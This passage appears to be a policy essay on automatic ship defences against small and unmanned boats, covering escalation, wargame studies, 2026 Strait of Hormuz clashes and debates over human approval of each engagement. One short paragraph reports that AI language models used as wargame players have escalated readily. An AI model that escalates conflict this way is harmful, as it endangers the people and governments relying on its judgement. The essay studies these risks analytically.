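Governments could make the intent of unmanned boats easier to judge by agreeing on how the boats should behave. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that existing rules for encounters at sea either require precautions an unmanned vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout, or don't cover such vessels. After a wargame he convened about a crisis in the South China Sea, the participants favoured publishing safety rules for American unmanned craft even if China refused to adopt them. If a navy announces that its unmanned boats will turn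 away when hailed, a captain can infer more about the intent of one that doesn't than is possible today. The benefit depends on the navy following its rule, and a government that wanted surprise could break it once to great effect.

### Three routes to a wider fight

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) defines escalation as a crisis growing in intensity, when countries use more force in the same place, or in scope, when they fight in more places. It treats escalation as a chain of actions and reactions in which each side responds to what it thinks the other has done. A shot that a captain regards as self-defence can therefore escalate a crisis if the other government interprets it differently.

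A defence can contribute to escalation by killing the wrong people, as the Vincennes did. The war in the Strait of Hormuz has produced several allegations of this kind, although they concern American drones, not ships' automatic guns. On 31 October 2026, Xinhua's *2 fishermen injured in U.S. drone attack on fishing boats* (2026) relayed a report by the Iranian agency Fars that two boats had been attacked south of Qeshm Island. Searchers rescued two more fishermen who had gone missing. Arab Times' *Iran claims US drone struck fishing boat off southern coast* (2026) reports that Iran's army said on 29 November that an American drone had hit a boat off Sirik with three people on board. Two went to hospital and the owner was missing.

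The US military had not acknowledged the November strike when FleetLeaks published *US Drone Strikes Fishing Boat Off Iran's Hormozgan Province* (2026) that day. The site noted that Tehran was considering mediators' proposals at the time and would probably make use of the story. A government can exploit an accusation even when it is accurate. A navy that can't show what it fired at is badly placed to answer such an accusation, whether or not it is true.

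A correct engagement can also escalate a conflict if the other side sees it as an attack. *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz* (Toropin, Anna and Finley, 2026) reports that on 30 August American forces saw Revolutionary Guards preparing to launch rockets carrying sea mines, and struck the launchers. It was the first American military action in a month. The Americans described it as a response to an obvious threat. Iran called it a deadly attack and vowed to retaliate, and within days the two sides were fighting again. Even if the Americans judged the launchers' purpose correctly, no mine had yet entered the water, so Iran could present the strike as the first shot.

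The last route to escalation is an automatic exchange of fire that is too fast for political leaders to control. One side's guard boat fires at an approaching craft, the other side's system registers a hostile act and fires back, and so on. If each reply takes 15 seconds, the two sides can exchange 16 replies in the four minutes of the running example, long before anyone has contacted either government.

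How far such an exchange could go depends mainly on the weapons' range. A close-in gun reaches a few kilometres, so it has no targets once the nearby boats are gone, and it can't bombard a port. The danger is greater with armed guard boats that can follow a target, or with networked weapons that respond to an attack on a distant ship.

### Does losing a machine calm a crisis?

Some of the best evidence suggests that destroying an unmanned craft is less likely to cause escalation than destroying a crewed one. No crew die, and the owner may prefer to let the matter drop. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that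 nobody had been on board.

A government can also deny losing an uncrewed craft more easily than a crewed one, because there is no pilot's family to answer to. After USS Boxer jammed Iranian drones in July 2019, Iran denied having lost any (Air Force Times, 2019).

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested the idea by dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that it had carried four people, who all died.

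All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give all three the crewed aircraft.

The discussions help explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". But three of the four teams worried about looking weak, and one planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia fired again.

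In these games, people died only when the aircraft was crewed, so the results could not separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having people on board. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario, in which the aircraft lost was either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. They evidently considered attacking a crewed aircraft more serious in itself.

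All the players were American, no opposing team responded to their moves, and elected leaders might have chosen differently. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if losses mount. His result concerns the side that loses a machine, and a government that loses 20 sailors to an explosive boat will care little that the boat had no crew.

Governments have less reason to refrain from destroying drones if they expect no retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. In a later book he calls the wider problem a moral hazard: leaders who risk no crew are readier to start confrontations, which become more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. The total risk could therefore rise or fall. If an incident with an unmanned boat is a tenth as likely to start serious fighting as one with a crewed boat, but happens fifteen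 times as often, the total risk is 50% higher.

### When the machines are making moves

Lin-Greenberg's players decided how to respond to a machine. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, examines what happens when machines make some of the decisions. Its wargame was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance its power, and all sides had autonomous systems.

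The speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Yuna Wong, the lead author, had wondered whether machines might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting grew until it killed people, and she recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding fairly well. Losing machines may be tolerable for a while, but that tolerance is of little use if the fighting spreads to people.

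Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. A navy might switch a ship to automatic mode only as a safety precaution, but a rival who found out could take it as preparation for a fight. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals meant to de-escalate. If the other side slows a boat to show that it means no harm, software may register only that the boat is still approaching.

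This was a single exploratory game with no comparison group, so it can show that fast automatic escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 with a stronger design, which randomly assigned how advanced a rival's AI appeared to be. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. That is reassuring about how people react to an automated opponent, but it doesn't contradict RAND, whose concern was what the systems did before people could react.

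More recent games have used AI models as players. Some of these models have escalated readily, and researchers disagree about why. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the objectives of the game matter more than any inclination in the model, though it acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the question. A language model that plays a head of state is very different from software that aims a ship's gun, but if the suggestion is right, it applies to both. If a defence's only objective is to let nothing reach the ship, that objective doesn't account for the harm a crisis would do.

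### The Strait of Hormuz in July and September 2026

On 7 July, American forces struck more than 80 targets in Iran and the strait, including over 60 small boats of the Revolutionary Guards, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New Round of Retaliatory Strikes Against Iran* (2026). CENTCOM described this as a response to attacks on merchant ships. The boat count is CENTCOM's own and doesn't separate boats with people on board from those without.

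Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran after attacks on vessels in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the strikes endangered a memorandum less than three weeks old and that Iran's military promised a "crushing response". The U.S. hit about 90 more targets the next day and about 140 on 11 July. On 12 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had temporarily closed the strait, according to Slayton (2026).

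This escalation was not automatic. The rounds came a day or more apart, and CENTCOM wrote in *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) that its forces had acted "at the direction of the Commander in Chief", meaning the president. The Americans also hit the 60 boats to reduce Iran's ability to attack later, which goes well beyond a ship defending itself against approaching boats.

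The September exchange is a better test of whether a crisis stays calm when nobody dies. American forces struck three Iranian oil tankers on 5 September after Iran fired ballistic missiles at US warships, according to the American military. On 8 September they destroyed five more. CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) attributed these strikes to two missile attacks on a warship in two days, and said the ship had evaded both and no Americans were hurt. The Oman Observer's *US hits 5 Iranian oil tankers, citing attempted strikes on warship* reported that Iran did not immediately confirm firing at the ship. gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reported CENTCOM's statement that it had ordered the tankers' crews to abandon ship first.

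Iran responded by launching missiles towards American targets in Jordan. Jordan's military said it intercepted 18 and two others landed in uninhabited areas, with no reported casualties, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. military says it destroyed 5 Iranian oil tankers* (2026). The Guards claimed to have struck a US base in Jordan and ships in the strait.

So missiles that missed a warship led to the loss of eight tankers and an attack involving a third country, although no American was hurt and no casualties were reported in Jordan. The warship did have a crew, and the American reaction resembles that of Lin-Greenberg's officers, who wanted a strong response even when the pilot had survived. But the United States and Iran were already at war. PBS reported that American bombing had killed at least five people earlier that week, so Iran had deaths to avenge.

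American officials had also vowed to strike three Iranian ships for every two that Iran hit. Even without software, a fixed ratio partly resembles an automatic response, because officials choose the reply before they know the circumstances. A president can still abandon the ratio, but would lose some credibility.

On 6 September, between the two tanker strikes, the Guards claimed to have attacked an American unmanned vessel as it tried to enter what they called a restricted area. The US military called this a "total lie", according to Rennolds and Barabas (2026), and no independent source has confirmed or refuted the claim. Two days later, CENTCOM justified its strikes by citing the attacks on a crewed warship, not any attack on an unmanned vessel. The theory of restraint predicts this, but CENTCOM would also have had no such attack to cite if the Guards had made the story up.

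The loss of an American underwater drone that week is slightly better evidence, since both sides agree that it happened. Iranian state television reported its capture. CENTCOM replied that the drone had malfunctioned and was an older model with no sensitive data on it, which suggests that the US government wanted to let the matter drop.

The following week, people were killed in a clash over an unmanned boat. A CENTCOM spokesman said that two small Iranian boats had tried to take a Saildrone, an American surveillance craft about 8 metres long, and that US forces had destroyed them (Toropin, 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, Associated Press). Iranian state media had reported a day earlier that two fishing boats had come under attack off the same coast and that several fishermen were missing. US officials said that an American drone had fired two missiles and killed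 most of those on board, according to The Yeshiva World's *HORMUZ CLASH*.

These reports probably describe the same event. If so, the two sides agree that American forces attacked two boats with people in them, but disagree about who those people were. No outside investigator has established who they were. The men could have been fishermen trying to tow away a valuable object they had found, in which case each account would be partly right.

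Iran had tried to take the same kind of craft before. In late August 2022 a Revolutionary Guards ship began towing a Saildrone. According to Shabtab News, officers on the patrol ship USS Thunderbolt radioed the Iranian crew that they were coming to retrieve American property, and the Iranians let the craft go. Days later an Iranian navy ship picked up two more in the Red Sea. Defense News (2022) reported that Iranian television described them as abandoned in shipping lanes, but according to Seapower, the US Navy said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. Iran returned them the next day.

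Nobody fired in 2022, when the countries were at peace and crews on both sides could talk to each other. In 2026 the countries were at war and a drone was watching over the Saildrone. The comparison can't show which of these differences explains the change in outcome, but it does show that an uncrewed boat keeps people out of danger only until someone comes to retrieve it.

### Boats sent to draw fire

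In peacetime, a government could send four unmanned boats carrying no explosives from its coast straight towards a rival country's destroyer in international waters. It would want the ship's automatic defence to fire first, so that the government could broadcast the pictures and claim a right to respond.

The defence works as designed. It tracks the four boats, warns them, gets no reply and sinks them. Better sensors might not have shown whether the boats carried explosives, because a sealed hull looks the same either way. Nobody dies, and most governments would probably not respond to the loss. The theory of restraint assumes that a government that loses boats would rather avoid a fight, but this one sent its boats to be sunk.

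A captain may have information that the system lacks. The same boats may have done this a few days earlier and turned away in the last kilometre, a vessel with a television crew may be following them, or the two foreign ministers may be due to meet in the morning. The Iran Primer reports that in April 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, said the Revolutionary Guards' harassment at sea typically came from "irresponsible actions by local commanders" and not from orders by the Iranian state. An officer who knows that will hesitate to treat an approach by four boats as the start of a war.

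Engineers could give software some of this, such as a record of earlier approaches, but they could hardly list in advance everything that might matter. A person can also ask who would benefit if the ship fired, and so recognise this plan.

Such knowledge changes how sure the captain should be before shooting. Let L be the cost of holding fire against a real attack, and C the cost of firing at boats that were harmless. If p is the chance that the attack is real, firing has the lower expected cost when

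p > C ÷ (C + L)

If sinking four empty boats by mistake would do a tenth as much harm as a hit on the destroyer, the captain should fire when the chance of an attack is above 9 per cent. If the mistake would start a war three times as harmful as the hit, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Whoever set the system's threshold estimated the harm of a mistake months ago, but the captain can revise that estimate on the day, for example if ministers are about to meet. Whatever the result, the law still requires a real sign of hostile intent.

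A captain who knows the politics still can't tell what is in the boats. One who is too worried about provocation could lose the ship to the one group of boats that is armed, and a rival who had watched the captain hold fire might send armed boats for that reason. The captain also needs to have heard about the television crew and the ministers. Unless somebody ashore has passed this on, an officer on night watch may have no more information than the software.

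Early warnings are useful even when no one is in the boats. If the ship hails them, signals, fires a warning shot and records it all, its government can publish the recording the same day. The rival's pictures of burning boats are then much less convincing as evidence of an unprovoked attack.

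## The arguments over how much human judgement should remain

A captain who knows the politics of a strait may judge four approaching boats better than software can, but doing so takes time. Nearly everyone in this debate wants people to keep some control over a ship's weapons, but they disagree about whether an officer can exercise judgement in advance, when switching on automatic fire, or must also judge each boat.

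### The case for automatic engagement

The case for letting a ship's defence fire by itself has four premises:

1. In a saturation attack there is no time to approve each engagement.
2. The system's errors are no worse than those of a person in a hurry.
3. The targets are objects, so a mistake costs little.
4. A commander who sets the limits beforehand has already exercised judgement.

If all four are true, a ship may engage craft automatically within its commander's limits.

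Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrates the lack of time with the Phalanx gun. An operator normally controls the gun directly but switches it to automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track and engage. But boats usually leave more time than missiles do. In the running example, one person can approve 11 engagements before the boats arrive, and the classifier flags only about nine. A navy that provides one reviewer and no helicopter is partly responsible for the shortage of time.

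A captain under attack, however, has to fight with the crew and the warning available. If the crew first notices the boats at 2 kilometres, one reviewer has time to approve only one engagement. Even then, someone may have time to decide whether an attack is happening. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues that nobody has a duty to judge each attacker separately when very many come at once. Somebody must still be able to override the system, particularly when it is about to start firing. So when time is too short to judge each boat, a person should still make one decision about many of them.

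Umbrello and De Bellis contrast the psychological volatility of people with the consistency of machines, and conclude that ethical autonomous weapons should replace people in war. The Vincennes supports their case, since the ship's system had the airliner's altitude right and the crew got it wrong. Machines may well make fewer errors than people in some waters, but nobody has published a test that compares a classifier with a ship's officers in the same crowded strait. Consistency also means that software which mistakes a local type of fishing boat for an attacker will probably do so on every ship, whereas if one officer makes that mistake, the officer on the next ship may not. Engineers could at least correct the fault on every ship at once, provided somebody notices it.

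Even some critics of autonomous weapons find the argument that the targets are objects persuasive. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* gives reasons for a ban but would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that engage only equipment. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, accept that milder human control might be enough for certain defensive weapons.

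For small boats, though, this is the weakest premise, because it holds only when the weapon works properly. A gun meant only for unmanned boats will kill five fishermen if the classifier takes their boat for an unmanned one. Missile defences run the same risk, as when Patriot classified the British Tornado as a missile. A supporter could reply that the ship should fire automatically only at boats the crew has good reason to think are empty, so that most mistakes would destroy only property. That would help a great deal, but the argument would then depend on detecting people aboard, which sensors do badly.

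The last premise, about judgement in advance, has the most official support. Horowitz holds that a person exercises judgement by authorising force before the weapon is in use. With Phalanx, he counts both the commander's authorisation and the operator's switch to automatic mode as judgement. He would drop the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" because they imply constant supervision, which even many ordinary weapons don't have. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace meaningful human control with command, partly because it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet a demand for control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise judgement before deployment, but also argues for a minimum level of human agency.

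Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch defend the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. For example, an officer who judges an area correctly at noon but can't stop the gun when a ferry arrives five minutes later has exercised judgement without keeping control.

The best reply is that every weapon involves some delay between the decision to fire and the impact. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, give the example of an enemy ship that surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it. They regard the ship's destruction as a tragedy but not a crime, although firing on a ship that has already clearly surrendered is a war crime. They add that this argument is less convincing if an autonomous weapon attacks days after its launch. In a strait, it becomes unconvincing much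 sooner because the traffic changes within minutes.

The premises are also hard to meet together. Time is shortest when the crew notices the boats late, but a crew that notices eight boats late may not know what else is nearby, which makes the commander's earlier judgement less reliable. The argument is strongest for a ship that has been watching the traffic closely, has set narrow limits and then meets a large attack.

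### The case for approving each engagement

The opposing case has three premises:

1. Killing someone requires a judgement about the particular situation.
2. Only a person present at the time can make that judgement.
3. Authorising fire in advance is not such a judgement.

If these are true, a person must approve each engagement that may kill. "Present" can include an operator watching remotely through a camera.

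Article 36, a British campaign organisation, has called since 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The International Human Rights Clinic reports that most supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control or that target people, and to require meaningful control over all others. Requiring meaningful control is less strict than requiring a person to approve every shot, since an effective veto might be enough.

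Armed forces have long killed people without judging each case. An artillery crew firing at an enemy position several kilometres away doesn't consider each soldier there, and the law allows this. But somebody has considered the position and has grounds for thinking the people in it are soldiers, whereas an officer who authorises fire over a stretch of water for the next ten minutes may not know who will be in it.

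Some philosophers also argue from dignity that a person should be killed only if someone who could have spared them has decided that they should die. This argument supports requiring careful approval much better than it supports requiring just any approval, because a person who glances at a grey shape for one second and presses "yes" hardly shows respect for whoever is on board.

Miller argues for requiring a person because software can't recognise innocence or act for a moral reason. Engineers have to give it substitutes, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else close by. But a human reviewer with 20 seconds also relies on substitutes, mainly the boat's speed, course and silence.

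The same difficulty arises in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were close, and he authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he thinks it should never make the decision, because it compares patterns and can't judge. His experience is awkward evidence for this, since human judgement failed. He limits his argument to close combat on land and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, though a strait full of fishing boats is more like the crowded city street he describes.

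A person can react to something nobody thought to put in the software, such as a man on deck holding up a child. This is the strongest argument for having someone look at each boat, but it depends on a picture clear enough to show the child.

Miller distinguishes between choosing a category of target before a mission, such as all enemy combatants in an area, and identifying a particular person as one of them during the mission. An officer who authorises fire before the boats arrive can do only the first. But if the crew has just checked every boat nearby and the authorisation lasts two minutes, the officer may know nearly as much as someone who approves each shot.

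The argument for having a person approve each engagement concerns only engagements that may kill, so it largely does not apply to a boat known to be unmanned. It still applies if a stray shell or the boat's own explosives could kill people on a nearby ferry. But crews rarely know that a boat is empty, and a crew that has watched one long enough to be sure will often also have time for a person to approve the strike. American forces, for example, had watched the Iranian mine-laying craft of late November 2026 from its launch, which left ample time for approval.

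The argument is weaker when waiting would get the crew killed. At 2 kilometres, the reviewer can give only one approval, which would leave at least seven of the eight boats still coming. A strict supporter might say that sailors accepted the risks of war and fishermen did not, and that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. That is a serious reason to take more risk before firing at a single doubtful boat, but a much less convincing reason to let seven explosive boats reach 300 sailors. If the warship is protecting merchant ships, their crews never agreed to fight either.

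Miller allows automatic fire against many attackers, with a working override, assuming there are no civilians in the area. He also considers a single attacker that is close to civilians and too fast for a person to judge reliably. A person ought to judge such a case but can't, which he calls an acute moral dilemma that may have different answers in different settings. A mass attack in a busy strait combines the two cases, with many attackers and civilians nearby.

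### Who answers for a wrong engagement

Even a well-supervised weapon can hit the wrong boat, so who should answer for a mistake is a separate question. Miller thinks that commanders, operators and the analysts who identify targets share moral responsibility, and that each also answers for their own part. On a ship, responsibility might be divided as follows.

| Form of supervision | Who answers first | That person's best excuse | Who answers if the excuse is good |
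|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | The person who said yes | False information from a screen or a colleague | Whoever supplied it, or fielded equipment with a known fault |
| Approval of a group | The person who approved the group | Another boat joined the group afterwards | Whoever let the system treat the new boat as approved |
| Veto | The operator who didn't stop the shot | Too little time or information | The commander who relied on a veto nobody could use |
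| Prior authorisation | The officer who set the limits | The system fired outside them | Those who built, tested and approved the system |

A navy can use a veto as an excuse by giving a junior sailor a stop button and three seconds to press it, then blaming the sailor for every mistake. Miller holds operators responsible for failing to override a system only if they had a practical chance to do so. If they had no such chance, the commander who arranged the watch should answer for the failed veto.

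Horowitz says that the commander who authorises an autonomous weapon for a mission is accountable for its use of force. This rule is clear, but it works less well when the targets change. If an approved formation scatters and a weapon then searches for its members, Just Security says it is unclear whether the original commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That phrase does not divide the responsibility between them.

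Critics worry that there may be nobody to punish when an autonomous weapon makes an unlawful attack. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and if the weapon attacks fishermen, an officer who set sensible limits on it did not intend that. But an honest human mistake can also leave nobody to punish. The captain of the Vincennes himself decided to fire on what turned out to be Iran Air Flight 655, and investigators found no negligence by the crew. The government can still owe an explanation and compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the flight.

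Automatic fire makes it harder to give that explanation. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, and he could say what he had believed and why. After an automatic engagement, perhaps nobody had any belief about the boat. States have already affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but the people in that chain can't explain a shot that none of them considered. Miller suggests closing such gaps by writing duties into people's jobs beforehand, and he would consider criminal liability for a whole unit when its members are jointly to blame. When responsibility is shared, everyone can feel that the mistake was mostly somebody else's, so the written duties need to be specific.

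### A classifier that errs less often than any officer

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless boats and misses 1 per cent of attackers, while the best officer gets 3 per cent of each wrong. It seems to follow that the officer should leave the decision to the classifier.

In the running example, with 32 harmless boats and eight attackers, the classifier alone would flag an average of 0.32 harmless boats per attack, or about one every three attacks. If the officer must also approve each shot and their mistakes are independent, that falls to about 0.01, or one every hundred attacks. The officer can therefore prevent nearly all the remaining wrongful sinkings despite being a worse judge than the classifier. But the officer also rejects some real attackers, which raises the average number missed from 0.08 to 0.32 per attack, or roughly one more every four attacks. An explosive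 boat that gets through could kill far more people than the officer saves.

A navy could reduce that drawback by letting the officer stop a shot only on clear evidence that the boat is harmless, such as people hauling in nets. The benefit also depends on the officer still thinking independently. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick raises this worry from the viewpoint of an executive officer, a ship's second-in-command, asking whether sailors will trust the AI enough to use it, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves."

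If there is no time to use both the classifier and the officer, the captain has to choose one. Sparrow and Lucas raise the objection that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so it is troubling to justify a weapon solely because it makes fewer mistakes. They don't settle the matter and suspect that they disagree with each other about it. But choosing the officer would triple the number of harmless boats hit, and it is hard to see how this respects the people in them. If the rule against attacking civilians exists mainly to protect civilians, the captain should use the classifier.

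Sparrow and Lucas also point out that even very reliable autonomous weapons might frighten commercial shipping away from an area. A merchant captain who doesn't trust the weapons will stay in port even if their error rate is low. That would matter in the Strait of Hormuz, where American warships are trying to keep traffic moving.

### A ship that could survive one hit

In a mass attack, a ship that can survive one hit gains only a little extra time for human approval. With one reviewer, it takes 175 seconds to approve eight engagements and finish the last one, or 155 seconds for seven. Accepting one hit therefore saves 20 seconds, so the boats can be about 400 metres closer when the crew notices them.

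Whether the ship would survive a hit matters much more with a single doubtful boat. The USS Cole survived its one hit, which killed 17 sailors. If a hit would kill 17 and the doubtful boat, if harmless, would carry five fishermen, the formula for weighing a mistaken shot against a real attack gives fewer expected deaths from firing when the chance of an attack is above 23 per cent (5 ÷ 22). If a hit would sink the ship and kill 200, the threshold drops to 2.4 per cent (5 ÷ 205).

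In the earlier example of quiet traffic, a flagged boat that ignored a warning had about a one in ten chance of being an attacker. By the calculation, the captain should hold fire if the ship would survive an attack, but fire if it would sink. Many people would still refuse to kill five probable fishermen on a 10 per cent chance of an attack, and the law requires a real sign of hostile intent. Their refusal is reasonable if killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, which the formula does not take into account. The thought experiment therefore counts against a fixed firing threshold for every ship, and gives some support to requiring human approval when only one boat is coming.

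An unmanned guard boat has less reason to fire early than a crewed ship, because no one on board can die. Sparrow and Lucas argue that what counts as a feasible precaution depends partly on the risk to the people taking it, so an unmanned vessel might have to go closer, use its sensors more openly or even wait for a person's authorisation. They also offer two counterarguments, that the craft has military value and that people elsewhere may depend on it. For a guard boat protecting a destroyer, the second is fairly strong during a mass attack but weak when a single unknown vessel is approaching slowly.

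### A boat carrying refugees

An officer responds to an attack by switching on automatic fire for ten minutes against unmanned boats within 3 kilometres. Six minutes later, a boat carrying 40 refugees enters the area. The passengers are lying under a tarpaulin, the boat has no transponder or working radio, and the classifier labels it an unmanned attacker.

The officer may have exercised judgement when giving the order, and the limits may have been reasonable at that moment. That could excuse the officer, as it excuses the submarine captain whose target surrendered too late for the torpedo to be stopped, but it does not make the shot right. The comparison is also imperfect, because somebody could still have stopped the gun.

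The boat's arrival was also somewhat predictable. At 6 knots it would have covered 1.1 kilometres in those six minutes, so it was about 4.1 kilometres from the ship when the officer switched the system on. If the crew had a camera with that range and didn't use it, the officer authorised fire without checking who was about to enter the area.

Under human approval, a reviewer would have a chance to notice an arm or a face in the refugees' boat, or to wonder why an attacker was moving at 6 knots in a 40-knot attack. This would not guarantee the refugees' safety, because a reviewer who saw a low boat with a tarpaulin might well press "yes". Under veto, their chances depend on whether the operator is looking at their boat or at one of the eight others.

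If the ship hits the boat, survivors will be in the water. Sparrow and Lucas discuss equipping larger unmanned vessels that can't take people on board with life rafts and emergency beacons to summon help. This equipment would take up space, but it would give armed guard boats some way to help people they had shot at by mistake.

### Intermediate proposals and what they cost

A navy could allow automatic fire only after a person has declared that an attack is under way. An operator who switches Phalanx to automatic mode is roughly making such a declaration. This rule would prevent the worst use of a classifier, which is letting it control a gun during an ordinary week, when 98 per cent of its flags are false. It would give less protection to fishing boats caught in a real attack, because the classifier would still flag one or two of them.

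Another option is to try reversible measures, such as jamming, before the guns may fire. Each safeguard takes time. Suppose a declaration takes 20 seconds and a failed attempt at jamming takes 30. The ship's two weapons could then complete the following numbers of engagements.

| Safeguard before automatic fire | Boats noticed at 6 km | At 3 km | At 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 12 | 6 |
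| Declaration | 28 | 10 | 2 |
| Jamming first | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Both, one after the other | 24 | 6 | 0 |

If the boats are detected at 6 kilometres, the ship has time for both safeguards and still has three times the engagements it needs for eight boats. At 3 kilometres it has time for either one, though jamming first leaves no spare engagements for failed shots. At 2 kilometres the two together use up all the time. A navy that wants more human judgement should therefore pay for earlier detection, for example by keeping a helicopter in the air. The crew could also jam while the officer is deciding, cutting the combined delay to 30 seconds.

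Automatic expiry would end each authorisation after a set time unless an officer renewed it. There is an old precedent at sea. Sparrow and Lucas note that international law prohibits drifting mines that don't disarm themselves within an hour, even though any one mine is unlikely to hit any one ship. For a gun in a strait, an hour would be far too long. The authorisation should end before a boat that nobody has checked can reach the area of automatic fire:

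longest authorisation = (distance out to which the crew has checked every contact − radius of automatic fire) ÷ speed of the fastest harmless boat

If the crew has checked everything within 6 kilometres and the gun covers 3, a refugee boat at 6 knots needs 16 minutes to cross the gap. A speedboat at 20 knots needs just under five minutes, and a jet ski at 40 knots needs less than two and a half. A ten-minute authorisation would therefore be defensible only where harmless traffic is slow. An officer would also have to keep renewing it during a battle, and the defence could lapse at a bad moment if the officer forgot. A warning shortly before expiry would help, but it would not prevent an officer from renewing by habit without checking the water.

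Requiring approval for any contact that may be crewed would focus human attention where mistakes are worst. Suppose the crew can establish that four of the nine flagged boats are empty. Reviewing the other five takes 100 seconds, and the ship has enough time for this if it detects the boats at 6 kilometres. But if the crew can't rule out people on any of the boats, all nine need approval. The rule also gives attackers a reason to make empty boats look crewed. Sparrow and Lucas discuss a similar idea, in which the weapon refers a decision to a supervisor whenever the risk of hitting an illegitimate target exceeds a set level. They point out that this assumes the weapon can assess the risk more easily than it can identify the target, which may be false. If a classifier confidently mistakes the refugee boat for an attacker, the decision won't be referred to a supervisor.

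Reviewing records after an attack takes no time during it, so the navy can combine review with any of the other safeguards. The records that the Senate committee wants would let investigators see what the system detected and whether anyone had a real chance to stop it. They would also help the navy correct a fault before it recurred on another ship. Review costs money, poses some risk to military secrets, and may make operators hesitate because they know that someone will examine their decisions. It can't protect the first boat that the system wrongly attacks, and how well it protects later ones depends on whether the investigators are independent of the officers who approved the system.
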